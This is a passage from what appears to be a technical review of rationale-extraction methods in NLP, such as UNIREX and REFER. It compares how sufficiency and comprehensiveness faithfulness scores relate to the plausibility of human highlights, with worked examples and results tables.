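The design gives up the main attraction of select-then-predict. The predictor reads every word, so words that the user never sees can directly affect the label. Verification shows only that the selected words are enough to produce the same label, not that they include all the evidence, or even the evidence that mattered most. If a classifier with two labels gives "positive" a probability of 0.98 on the full review and 0.51 on the selection, the selection passes verification even though the drop of 0.47 is a very poor sufficiency score.

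Many selections may pass verification, and some will be useless. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that "nice" would probably still be too trivial to help. A developer could use a highlight-trained selector to pick the most human-like selection that passes. The user would then know that those words can produce the label, but the original prediction might have depended on others. Predict-select-verify therefore supports a weaker claim than select-then-predict appears to support, but anyone with access to the predictor can check that weaker claim.

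They suggest finding more informative selections by asking why the model preferred its label to a particular alternative. The user chooses another label and marks the words that seem to support it. If the predictor gives that label from those words alone, the method searches for the smallest addition that restores the original prediction. The predictor must handle incomplete texts, so they fine-tuned BERT on randomly masked examples as well as full ones.

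In one test example, the model classified a business article headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit" as science and technology. Without the headline, the model classified the article correctly. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" alone brought back the error. Few people would highlight "Users" as a reason to call an article science and technology, but a developer can use the word's effect to see where the model goes wrong. The paper presents the method through selected examples, without a user study. The method finds the additions by brute-force search, which takes a lot of computation for long texts.

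### What plausibility is still good for

An explanation that nobody can understand is of little use, however accurate it is. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, keeps plausibility among its criteria because plausibility makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) challenges its use as a criterion. Easier acceptance is a benefit only if the model deserves to be believed. Ease of interpretation is a separate matter, since a selector can produce readable selections by choosing unbroken passages, as FRESH does in one version, without learning which passages people find convincing.

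*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) makes a stronger case for plausibility. It argues that users may benefit more from an explanation that fits their context and existing knowledge than from exhaustive detail about an algorithm. A patient who wants to understand a diagnosis may have little use for a list of influential words. But the paper treats plausibility as only one of five criteria, and says that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful or true. One expert it quotes warns that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in medicine. Its position is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's as long as users know which kind of explanation they are getting.

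Human-like selections might also help people make better decisions, which would be a good reason to use them but would not show that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by learning to trust the better-looking explanations, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

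*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which AI explanations made people more likely to agree with a model whether or not it was right. It proposes judging explanations by whether they help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. By that standard, a highlight-trained selector that always finds a persuasive phrase could do worse than one whose selections look strange when the model is wrong.

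Highlight supervision may also improve the model itself. A cancer classifier that learns to use symptoms should work better at a new hospital than one that relies on hospital names. The FEVER results of Glockner and colleagues weakly support this, because highlight supervision slightly improved the labels once giveaway phrases in the claims no longer helped. This is a reason to train on human highlights even if Jacovi and Goldberg are entirely right about explanations. However, a more accurate model's selection can still misrepresent how the model reached a particular label.

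The hardest problem for Jacovi and Goldberg's position is a practical one, because researchers who cannot use plausibility as evidence of faithfulness need some other test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Nobody can directly observe a model's decision process, so researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect perfect faithfulness, which they call a "unicorn". They want measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or kind of input, and they leave developing those measures to future research.

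## The view that both properties can be trained for together

If plausibility and faithfulness are separate properties, a developer could write a loss for each and train on both. Chan and colleagues built UNIREX on this idea. They argue that the guarantee of faithfulness in select-then-predict models reduces accuracy too much, because the predictor never receives most of the text. In UNIREX, the classifier reads the full text, so the words the selector marks for the user explain the label only if the classifier depends on them. UNIREX adds losses meant to create this dependence.

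### The UNIREX objective

Write C(t) for the label loss on a text t, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The classifier reads three versions of each example: the full text x, the selection r and the remainder x∖r. The total loss is

L = C(x) + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_highlight

with

L_comp = max(−δ_c, C(x) − C(x∖r)) + δ_c

L_suff = max(−δ_s, C(r) − C(x)) + δ_s

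The α terms are weights, and δ_c and δ_s are margins. The comprehensiveness loss falls as the classifier gets worse at predicting the label from the remainder. The margin limits this decrease, because otherwise the classifier could keep lowering the total loss by getting even worse.

In the earlier invented example, the classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.84 on "Interesting movie about" and 0.35 on the other ten words. If "positive" is correct, the three label losses are 0.105, 0.174 and 1.050. With invented margins of δ_c = 1 and δ_s = 0.1, the comprehensiveness loss is about 0.06 and the sufficiency loss about 0.17. The comprehensiveness loss would reach zero if the probability on the other ten words fell to 0.33.

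UNIREX computes both losses at several selection lengths and averages them, as ERASER does for its scores. Chan and colleagues used the correct label in the losses, rather than the predicted label used in the scores, because the predicted label keeps changing during training.

The selector and the classifier can be separate language models or share an encoder. Picking the top k% of words blocks the gradient, so when the models are separate, the label, sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses update only the classifier, and the highlight loss updates only the selector. When they share an encoder, it learns from all four losses, and each part has its own small output layer.

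When the selector and classifier are separate models, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses change only the classifier, which adapts to the selections. The selector learns to imitate the annotator just as it would without those losses. This could still be an improvement, because if the classifier comes to depend on the words that people would mark, those words become an accurate explanation of its predictions.

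The two added losses also simplify when their weights are equal and neither has reached its margin:

α[C(x) − C(x∖r)] + α[C(r) − C(x)] = α[C(r) − C(x∖r)]

The full-text terms cancel, and the remaining terms train the classifier to predict the correct label from the selected text and to fail to predict it from the unselected text. Chan and colleagues found that equal weights of 0.5 usually worked best.

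### Adding the faithfulness losses

The clearest test compares two versions that use separate models for the selector and the classifier. DLM-P trains the selector on human highlights and the classifier on labels, and DLM-FP adds the sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses. The table gives averages over three runs, with the spread after each ± sign.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, DLM-P | Comprehensiveness, DLM-FP | Sufficiency, DLM-P | Sufficiency, DLM-FP |
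|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.142 ± 0.008 | 0.319 ± 0.090 | 0.255 ± 0.007 | 0.167 ± 0.036 |
| Movies | 0.024 ± 0.003 | 0.283 ± 0.217 | 0.238 ± 0.004 | 0.216 ± 0.005 |
| CoS-E | 0.180 ± 0.016 | 0.293 ± 0.043 | 0.390 ± 0.035 | 0.321 ± 0.070 |
| MultiRC | 0.127 ± 0.010 | 0.135 ± 0.072 | 0.322 ± 0.017 | 0.165 ± 0.029 |
| e-SNLI | 0.311 ± 0.011 | 0.335 ± 0.018 | 0.371 ± 0.032 | 0.346 ± 0.023 |

Both scores improve on all five datasets. Token F1 overlap with the human highlights changes by only 0.012 on SST and by less on the other datasets, as expected, because the selector's training signal is the same in both versions. The classifier gets worse at its task on every dataset, by 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points.

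The size of the improvement is much less consistent. Both scores clearly improve on SST, but only sufficiency does on MultiRC, and on e-SNLI both changes are about as large as the spread across runs. On Movies, average comprehensiveness rises more than tenfold, but the runs differ so much that another three runs could give a very different average.

An ordinary classifier is a useful reference point because it has no faithfulness training. Integrated gradients estimates each word's influence by adding up gradients at steps between a blank input and the real text. Chan and colleagues used only three steps in their main comparison to keep the amount of computation similar across methods, and on SST this gave a comprehensiveness of 0.119 and a sufficiency of 0.258. With 1,000 steps, the same classifier reached 0.278 and 0.195. DLM-FP's 0.319 and 0.167 are a little better, but the difference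 is within the spread. DLM-FP has a larger advantage in plausibility, with an AUPRC of 0.86 against 0.59, and it produces a selection more than 2,000 times faster.

### Training a classifier to rely on a given choice of words

If a classifier can adapt to a selector, it might adapt to almost any choice of words. An ablation on SST tests this by replacing the trained selector with a fixed rule, while the classifier trains with the sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses. The rule picks random words, the words people highlighted, the words they did not highlight, or the words with the highest integrated gradients.

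| Words the classifier trains to rely on | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.171 ± 0.040 | 0.327 ± 0.050 |
| Human highlights | 0.232 ± 0.088 | 0.249 ± 0.021 |
| Complement of the human highlights | 0.242 ± 0.010 | 0.357 ± 0.019 |
| Gradient-based selections | 0.292 ± 0.051 | 0.171 ± 0.038 |

The complement does as well as the human highlights on comprehensiveness. The gap of 0.010 is far smaller than the spread of 0.088, so it is no evidence that the complement is better. But because the two do equally well, a good comprehensiveness score after this training does little to show whether the selected words were sensible evidence. Even the gradient-based selections, which have the highest average, are not clearly ahead of the human highlights given the spreads.

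Sufficiency separates the choices much better than comprehensiveness does. The human highlights beat their complement by 0.108, several times the spread of either, and the gradient-based selections do better still. This is probably because doing well on the sufficiency loss requires the classifier to predict the label from the selected words, which is hard if they are "the", "movie" and "about". Doing well on the comprehensiveness loss only requires it to fail on the remainder, and it can learn to fail on any kind of fragment it can recognise. Random selections are hard to tell apart from their remainders, which would fit their lower comprehensiveness.

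The comparison may slightly disadvantage the human highlights. They mark words without ranking them, so at the shortest selection lengths the choice among the marked words is presumably arbitrary. Gradients rank every word, and because they come from the classifier, the selections based on them can change as it learns.

### REFER lets the losses reach the selector

*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) uses the same four losses with a separate selector and classifier, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses update both parts. The highlight loss still updates only the selector. The selector can therefore learn which words this classifier needs, as well as which words people mark.

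To make this possible, they need a substitute for the missing gradient at the step that turns word scores s into a mask z(s) containing the top k% of words. Their substitute compares two masks:

∇_s L ≈ z(s + ε) − z(s − λ∇_z L + ε)

Here ε is random noise, and ∇_z L estimates how the loss would change if each word's entry in the mask increased. λ controls how far this estimate shifts the scores, and the method, called AIMLE, sets λ automatically. The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but with ordinary gradient descent that would move the selector towards masks with a higher loss.

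Suppose the selector may pick only one word and scores "about" at 1.0 and "Interesting" at 0.8, so it picks "about". The estimated change in loss is −0.5 for "Interesting" and 0 for "about". If we ignore the noise and set λ to 1, the shifted scores are 1.3 for "Interesting" and 1.0 for "about", so the second mask contains "Interesting". Subtracting the second mask from the first gives a gradient of 1 for "about" and −1 for "Interesting". A training step against this gradient lowers the score of "about" and raises that of "Interesting".

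Ghasemi Madani and Minervini tested three versions on two datasets. The last column gives label F1 for e-SNLI and accuracy for CoS-E.

| Dataset | Losses added to the label loss | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Token F1 | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Highlights | 0.313 | 0.177 | 0.79 | 87.8% |
| e-SNLI | Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.44 | 90.7% |
| e-SNLI | All three | 0.309 | 0.040 | 0.81 | 91.1% |
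| CoS-E | Highlights | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.70 | 61.4% |
| CoS-E | Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | 0.280 | 0.000 | 0.38 | 63.2% |
| CoS-E | All three | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.69 | 64.2% |

The e-SNLI results are the best evidence that one model can do well on both plausibility and faithfulness. The version trained with all three added losses has the highest overlap with human highlights and the highest label score. Its sufficiency is close to zero, and its comprehensiveness is about the same as that of the other versions.

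The results on CoS-E are less encouraging. Adding the faithfulness losses to highlight training lowered comprehensiveness from 0.183 to 0.121, although one of those losses is meant to raise it. The paper's abstract reports a 3% gain over earlier systems on this dataset in a composite score for faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. In the paper's table, however, the full version of REFER has a composite score of 0.808 and DLM-FP has 0.813. The table gives no spreads, so neither system is clearly ahead.

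To look for a trade-off, they trained REFER on CoS-E with nine combinations of weights for the faithfulness and highlight losses. They found "a slight reverse correlation" between the two properties, and concluded that their method could not improve the trade-off beyond a certain level. The table suggests a larger trade-off in at least one case. Adding the highlight loss to the CoS-E version trained only for faithfulness reduced comprehensiveness from 0.280 to 0.121 and worsened sufficiency from 0.000 to 0.149. However, when they varied the share of training examples with human highlights from 0.1% to 100%, faithfulness showed no clear relation to that share.

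### The classifier still reads the unmarked words

Neither system has the guarantee that comes with select-then-predict. Changing "disappointed" to "delighted" in the film review may change a UNIREX classifier's label even if the selector still marks the same three words. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses discourage this on average, but they do not rule it out for any particular text.

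REFER's design is less clear. The introduction describes a classifier that uses the selected words to make its prediction, which sounds like select-then-predict. But the label loss in the paper uses the full text, and the system diagram shows the sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses as separate calculations. Most of the results fit a classifier that reads the full text, since one that read only the selection would normally have a sufficiency of zero. The version without highlights does have a sufficiency of exactly zero on both datasets, which the paper does not explain.

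UNIREX resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify without the verification step. Its sufficiency loss makes the marked words alone more likely to give the same label, but UNIREX does not check this for each prediction.

Wrong predictions remain a weakness of training for both properties, because human highlights support the correct label. By default, the UNIREX selector does not receive the predicted label, so when the selector and classifier are separate models, the selector marks the same words whatever label the classifier predicts.

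Ghasemi Madani and Minervini compared REFER's correct and wrong predictions. Sufficiency worsened from 0.049 on correct predictions to 0.157 on wrong ones, while token F1 was still 0.70, down from 0.80. They suggest that the model does not rely strongly on the human-like words when it makes a mistake. Comprehensiveness fell only from 0.331 to 0.306, so the evidence for this is mainly the change in sufficiency. The result is still a reason for caution, because the selections remain fairly human-like when they explain the prediction less well.

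### Training on the evaluation score

Both systems train with losses closely related to the scores later used to judge their faithfulness. In UNIREX's shared-encoder version, the scores closely follow the losses. On SST, training with only the comprehensiveness loss gave a comprehensiveness of 0.350 but a sufficiency of 0.310. With only the sufficiency loss, the scores were 0.166 and 0.152, and with both losses they were 0.302 and 0.113. Chan and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the two losses complement each other. It also means that a good score on either measure may simply reflect which loss the developer included.

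Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tested how far the scores can rise without better explanations. They trained a BERT model to recognise whether an input was an original text, a selection or a remainder, and which label it went with. For an original text, the system returned the ordinary classifier's output. It gave the associated label a probability of 1 for a selection and 0 for a remainder.

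On Movies, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based selections from 0.18 to 0.89, while the selections themselves and the labels' F1 of 92.4% did not change. On MultiRC, it raised the comprehensiveness of randomly selected words from 0.10 to 0.75, even though those words were chosen without using the classifier.

UNIREX and REFER contain no such detector, and nothing suggests that their developers wanted to inflate the scores. But a single network could learn something similar. It could reduce the losses by relying on the selected words whenever it reads a full text, which is the aim. It could also learn to recognise fragments and respond to them differently, while treating full texts much as before. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness, as Chan and colleagues do for a combined score, makes the problem plain:

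[m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j] − [m(x)_j − m(r)_j] = m(r)_j − m(x∖r)_j

The combined score no longer includes the probability on the full text. The full text still determines the predicted label j, but otherwise the score depends only on how the classifier responds to two fragments of the kinds it was trained on.

Hsia and colleagues criticise sufficiency and comprehensiveness because a system can improve its scores on them without explaining anything better. So the gains from UNIREX may be real, but its own scores cannot establish that. Hsia and colleagues do not object to optimising scores in general. Researchers had to build better vision systems to lower the error on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark.

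Tests on unfamiliar data are also inconclusive. Chan and colleagues trained models on SST and applied them to other kinds of text without further training. On Yelp reviews, DLM-FP had a comprehensiveness of 0.265, against 0.138 for DLM-P. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, it scored 0.167 against 0.122, even though both models detected hate speech very poorly, with an F1 of about 10%. Chan and colleagues conclude that faithfulness can carry over to new tasks when accuracy does not. This is possible, since a bad prediction can have a faithful explanation, but a learned response to fragments could also carry over.

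REFER's results on HANS come closer to an independent check. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that use shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share the same words. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained REFER on e-SNLI with and without the added losses. On HANS, the added losses raised comprehensiveness from 0.272 to 0.320 and improved sufficiency from 0.305 to 0.071, while accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.1%. The added losses might have made the selections more faithful without removing the shortcuts, because marking the right words does not by itself teach a model how they relate to one another. These results give no sign that the model had begun to use the words as a person would.

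## What sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure when the predictor reads only the selection

UNIREX and REFER score a classifier that reads the full text, so m(x) has a clear meaning in the formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor reads only the selected text, so neither score measures quite what its name suggests.

### Why sufficiency is always zero

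The model's output on a full text x is the predictor's output on the selection r, so m(x) = m_p(r). To compute sufficiency, the developer keeps only the selection and gives it to the predictor, which returns m_p(r) again:

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j = m_p(r)_j − m_p(r)_j = 0

The derivation doesn't depend on which words r contains. A selector scores zero whether it picks "Interesting movie about" or "of Iran, only". Every select-then-predict model gets this score, with or without highlight supervision, although zero would be an excellent score for an ordinary classifier.

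Running the whole model on r, selector included, can give a different result. The selector might cut "Interesting movie about" down to "Interesting", and the score would then measure how the selector treats fragments. Averaging over several selection lengths also changes the result, but only because a predictor trained on, say, 20% of each text has to classify from 1% or 50% of it.

### Changing the reference

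A developer can also take m(x) from a model that reads the full text. Suppose the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.84 on the selection and 0.60 on the full review, which is much longer than anything in its training. A separate full-text classifier gives 0.90 on the review and 0.78 on the selection. All these numbers are invented, but they show how far one selection's score can move:

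| What the score compares | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Predictor on the selection, twice | 0.84 − 0.84 = 0.00 |
| Predictor on the full text and on the selection | 0.60 − 0.84 = −0.24 |
| Full-text classifier on the full text, predictor on the selection | 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06 |
| Full-text classifier on the full text and on the selection | 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12 |

The −0.24 mostly reflects how badly the predictor handles long inputs. The 0.06 comes from comparing two models that may simply differ in how confident they tend to be. The 0.12 is a proper sufficiency score, but for the full-text classifier, and attaching a different predictor to the selector would not change it.

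Papers do not always specify what reads the full text when it serves as the reference. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023), for example, scores a select-then-predict model against "the model's predictions on the entire input text". Chan and colleagues also use the full text as the reference in their formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which they apply to both select-then-predict models and UNIREX.

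The idea behind the scores was originally about the data. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, required a selection R to satisfy two conditions:

p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)

H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

Here Y is the correct label, X the full text, Rᶜ the unselected text, H the remaining uncertainty about the label and h a fixed margin. The conditions require that the selection predict the label as well as the full text does, and that the unselected text predict it clearly worse. DeYoung and colleagues built on this work but used a model's probabilities, which makes sense for explaining a classifier that reads the full text. The first condition becomes trivial when the predictor reads only r.

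Comparing accuracy with that of a full-text classifier stays closer to the original idea of sufficiency. FRESH nearly matched such a classifier on film reviews, which is good evidence that its selections keep most of the useful information.

### Comprehensiveness and unfamiliar input

Comprehensiveness does vary between selections. With m(x) = m_p(r), it becomes

comprehensiveness = m_p(r)_j − m_p(x∖r)_j

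Comprehensiveness is hard to interpret here because its second term is the predictor's probability on x∖r, the words the selector leaves out, and the predictor was trained only on selections. If the probability falls when the input is "the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar kind of text. The score combines the two effects.

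Differences in the text that predictors are trained on could bias a comparison between selectors. A predictor trained on human highlights of film reviews receives mostly opinions, so a remainder full of plot summary will be very unlike its training inputs. If a selector trained without highlights passes on a wider mix of words, the remainder may be closer to what its predictor saw in training. The two models could then differ in comprehensiveness even if they relied on their selections equally.

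*What to Learn, and How* shows how much unfamiliar input can affect accuracy. On MultiRC, a BERT classifier trained on full texts was 68% accurate on full texts and 74% accurate when all words except the human highlights were deleted. Replacing those words with BERT's mask token instead lowered accuracy below 68%, even though the same highlights were visible. Once the classifier had also trained on highlight-only texts, deleting and masking gave similar results, so the earlier gap between them came largely from the altered text's effect on the classifier.

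The size of this effect seems to depend on the set-up. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found similar sufficiency scores whether they deleted or masked the other words.

One remedy is to train the classifier on altered texts. Hsia and colleagues discuss proposals to retrain it after erasing the important words, or to include randomly masked texts in its training from the start. They object that a retrained classifier is no longer the one that needed explaining. Including masked texts from the start avoids that objection, but the developer has to decide to do this before training.

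### How a relevant selection can score near zero

Even a predictor that handles every fragment sensibly can give a low comprehensiveness score to words it relies on. Take an invented predictor that counts favourable sentences and ignores all others. If it reads n of them, it gives "positive" a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−wn))

where w is the weight of each sentence. With no favourable sentences, the probability is 0.5. The table uses the predictor's output on the full text as the reference.

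| Weight w | Favourable sentences in the text | Favourable sentences selected | Full text | Remainder | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

In the first four rows, the predictor treats every favourable sentence alike, but the score ranges from 0.01 to 0.49. The 0.01 is so low because the evidence is redundant, with four other sentences still supporting the label. Selecting more of these sentences raises the score, so a selector with a larger word budget has an advantage. In the last row, the predictor is close to chance, and no selection could change its output much.

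If the reference is the predictor's output on the selection, the second row gets worse. The one selected sentence, which is favourable, gives 0.73 and the remaining four give 0.98, so comprehensiveness is −0.25. The predictor based the label entirely on the selected sentence, but the negative score suggests that the selection counted against that label.

Real classifiers behave in much the same way. On Movies, Hsia and colleagues found that classifiers trained on full reviews gave their predicted label an average probability of 85.8% when given only the selected tenth of the words, and 77.7% when given only the other nine tenths. In the ERASER results, the classifier for the long medical articles had an F1 of only 0.429. LIME's comprehensiveness there was 0.006, against −0.001 for random scores, so the metric barely distinguished this explanation method from chance.

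### How human highlights score

If the two scores tracked good evidence, the words people mark should score well. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using SST, Movies, MultiRC, FEVER, e-SNLI and WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. They trained four kinds of model on full texts, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT.

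Human highlights did not reliably score well. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model, their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5. Carton and colleagues report sufficiency as one minus the fall in probability, so their scores of 0.77 for e-SNLI and 0.85 for MultiRC mean that the probability fell by about 0.23 and 0.15. On five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest. Taken at face value, these sufficiency scores would mean that human highlights explain weak models better than strong ones.

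Individual examples show several causes:

- An annotator marked one insult in an abusive comment and missed another. Removing the marked insult lowered the probability by only 0.001.
- A FEVER highlight omitted the title of the album that the claim was about, so the classifier could not use the rest.
- In an e-SNLI pair, the annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which do contradict each other, but the model had apparently not learned this. The fall in probability was 0.998.
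- A friendly comment had no highlight at all, because there was no attack to mark. The empty highlight got a nearly perfect sufficiency score, since the model predicted "no attack" even without any text.

The last case led them to a correction based on the model's output for an empty input, ∅:

null difference = m(x)_j − m(∅)_j

normalised sufficiency = 1 − [m(x)_j − m(r)_j] / null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = [m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j] / null difference

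The normalised metrics set negative differences to zero and limit the results to between 0 and 1, and higher values are better for both. Suppose a model gives "no attack" a probability of 0.97 on a friendly comment and 0.94 on an empty input. An empty highlight lowers the probability by only 0.03, but its normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.03/0.03 = 0. Normalisation removed most of the apparent sufficiency of the "no attack" highlights on WikiAttack and evened out comprehensiveness between the two labels on FEVER.

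The correction does not make sufficiency informative for a select-then-predict model, because the fall is always zero and every selection gets a normalised score of 1. It helps more with comprehensiveness when a predictor is weak or biased towards one label, but dividing by a small null difference can exaggerate trivial changes, which is why logistic regression got very high normalised scores on SST. The correction also does not solve the problem of redundancy, since it would raise the 0.01 in the second row of the table above to only 0.02.

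Carton and colleagues measured redundancy by dropping random shares of words from the highlights and recalculating both scores. On the two film-review datasets and WikiAttack, sufficiency fell slowly while comprehensiveness fell quickly. Many highlighted words in these datasets carry the same signal, so a model can still predict the label from the highlights after losing a few words, and can also predict it from the rest of the text once those few words are included. On MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI, sufficiency fell quickly, probably because the highlighted words depend on one another. A selector that imitated annotators perfectly would show the same patterns, so a low comprehensiveness score may reflect the dataset more than the model.

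They also found that probability and accuracy can move in different directions. SST and MultiRC had almost the same sufficiency, but showing RoBERTa only the highlights lowered its accuracy on SST and raised it on MultiRC. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also kept changing during training after accuracy had settled, sometimes enough to reverse a close comparison.

### Sufficiency and what models learn from highlights

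A good sufficiency score might still help a developer decide which highlights to train on. Kamp and colleagues tested this with four language models with 110 to 160 million parameters, on six datasets including SST and e-SNLI. They trained each model to identify the highlighted words, and separately trained it to classify texts, adding a loss that drew its attention towards those words. They expected both kinds of training to work better where the highlights alone were sufficient.

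The results supported neither expectation. Sufficiency had no clear relation to how well the models learned to find highlighted words. BERT tended to gain more from the attention loss on datasets with better sufficiency, but with only six datasets, the correlation of −0.49 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

The results for individual texts went the other way. They compared the tenth of texts where removing the context lowered the probability of the correct label most with the tenth at the opposite end. On the task where each model had gained most from highlights, accuracy was higher on the first group by 62 percentage points for BERT and 75 for GPT-Neo, but by only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. Part of the pattern probably follows from how their score is calculated. The probability of the correct label can fall a long way only if it was high on the full text, and in those cases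 the model was usually right.

Kamp and colleagues suggest calling the score "contextual impact", because it measures what the unmarked words add or take away. The name suits select-then-predict models, whose predictor never receives the unmarked words. The direct impact of those words is therefore zero by design, and the score does not measure any influence they have on the selector.

### What the scores can still do

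The scores have practical advantages. As *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) notes in its work on hate speech, they need no human highlights. DeYoung and colleagues point out that they are also cheap to compute, since they don't require a separate measurement for each word. And on a reasonably accurate classifier, they can distinguish some explanations from random ones. These ERASER results are for classifiers that read the full text:

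| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Attention | Random | Sufficiency: LIME | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.212 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.029 | −0.079 | 0.052 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.223 | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.217 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.437 | 0.105 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.583 | 0.487 |

LIME beats random scores in every comparison, while attention barely beats them overall and does worse than them on sufficiency for e-SNLI. This fits the doubts about attention as an explanation. However, LIME has an advantage because it chooses words by perturbing the text, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness test those words in a similar way.

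A random baseline is even more useful for select-then-predict models. Let q be a random selection of the same length as r. Subtracting q's comprehensiveness from r's gives

m_p(x∖q)_j − m_p(x∖r)_j

The m(x) term cancels, so it no longer matters which model supplies it. Both inputs are remainders of the same length, so the subtraction should also remove some of the effect of unfamiliar text, but not all of it, because x∖q will usually still contain many of the words that the selector prefers. For sufficiency, which was automatically zero, the same subtraction gives m_p(q)_j − m_p(r)_j, which at least depends on the selected words. Lower is still better, so a negative result favours r.

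The two scores can still disagree. Suppose a classifier gives a label a probability of 0.95 on the full text. The probability is 0.93 on selection A alone and 0.90 on the text without A. For selection B, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.50. A has the better sufficiency, 0.02 against 0.25, and B has the better comprehensiveness, 0.45 against 0.05. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible and argue that choosing a score is therefore not neutral. The choice has to depend on what the explanation is meant to show about the model. If it is meant to show only that the predictor read nothing but the selected words, neither score is needed, because the architecture guarantees this. If it is meant to show that no other words would have supported the label, comprehensiveness is the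 relevant score.

Comparing selectors trained with and without highlights brings a further difficulty, because each usually comes with a predictor trained on its own selections. Scoring both with one shared predictor removes that difference, but the scores then describe the shared predictor. It is best to report both versions, and to keep the following the same for the two selectors:

- the model and the input that supply m(x)
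- the number of selected words, and whether they form phrases or are scattered
- the way of hiding words, and how much practice the predictors have had with texts altered in that way
- the test examples, and whether the score follows the predicted or the correct label
- the baselines, which should include random selections of equal length and an empty input, over several training runs
- the predictors' accuracy, as far as possible, since a predictor near chance will make any selection look unimportant

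## Scores of extractors trained with and without human highlights

A fair test would be to train the same select-then-predict model with and without the highlight loss, keeping everything else fixed. Two groups have come close to this. DeYoung and colleagues made the comparison with the jointly trained model of Lei and colleagues, but measured only label scores and overlap with human highlights. Chan and colleagues made it with two later models and also measured comprehensiveness.

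### The jointly trained model in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues report that training degenerated in some of their runs, apparently those with an overlap of exactly zero. Excluding these runs leaves two of the seven datasets, Movies and e-SNLI.

| Dataset | Highlight loss | Label F1 | Token F1 | Intersection-over-union F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | No | 0.920 | 0.322 | 0.012 |
| Movies | Yes | 0.914 | 0.285 | 0.124 |
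| e-SNLI | No | 0.903 | 0.379 | 0.261 |
| e-SNLI | Yes | 0.917 | 0.692 | 0.693 |

On e-SNLI, the highlight loss greatly raised both overlap measures. On Movies, token F1 fell while the span measure rose tenfold. This can happen when a selector switches from scattered words to whole phrases, which match more spans even if they include fewer highlighted words in total. The annotation may also have contributed, because the training highlights for Movies are partial but the test highlights are meant to be exhaustive. A selector that imitates the training highlights will therefore miss many of the words highlighted in the test set.

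The label scores changed by 0.006 and 0.014, differences too small to mean much without a reported spread over repeated runs. On e-SNLI, the selector chose substantially different words, but the predictor did about as well as before. Both sets of words may contain enough evidence for the label. The scores also cannot rule out that the predictor was using something other than the words' meaning.

On FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, only the version without highlights had zero overlap. Highlight supervision may therefore keep training from failing, a practical benefit unrelated to explanation. *What to Learn, and How* describes the usual failure, in which the selector chooses every word or none, and reports that training the predictor on full texts first seemed to help.

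ERASER's stronger baseline also trains its selector on highlights, but separately from the predictor. On e-SNLI, it reached almost the same token F1 as the jointly trained model, 0.701 against 0.692, but a label F1 of only 0.733 against 0.917. The baseline selects single tokens on e-SNLI, so the gap there cannot be due to selecting only whole sentences, which DeYoung and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the baseline's worse performance. Its predictor was trained on human highlights but then received the selector's choices, including its mistakes, which probably hurt. The jointly trained selector could also adapt its choices to its predictor, and overlap scores don't measure that adaptation.

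### FRESH and A2R with highlights added

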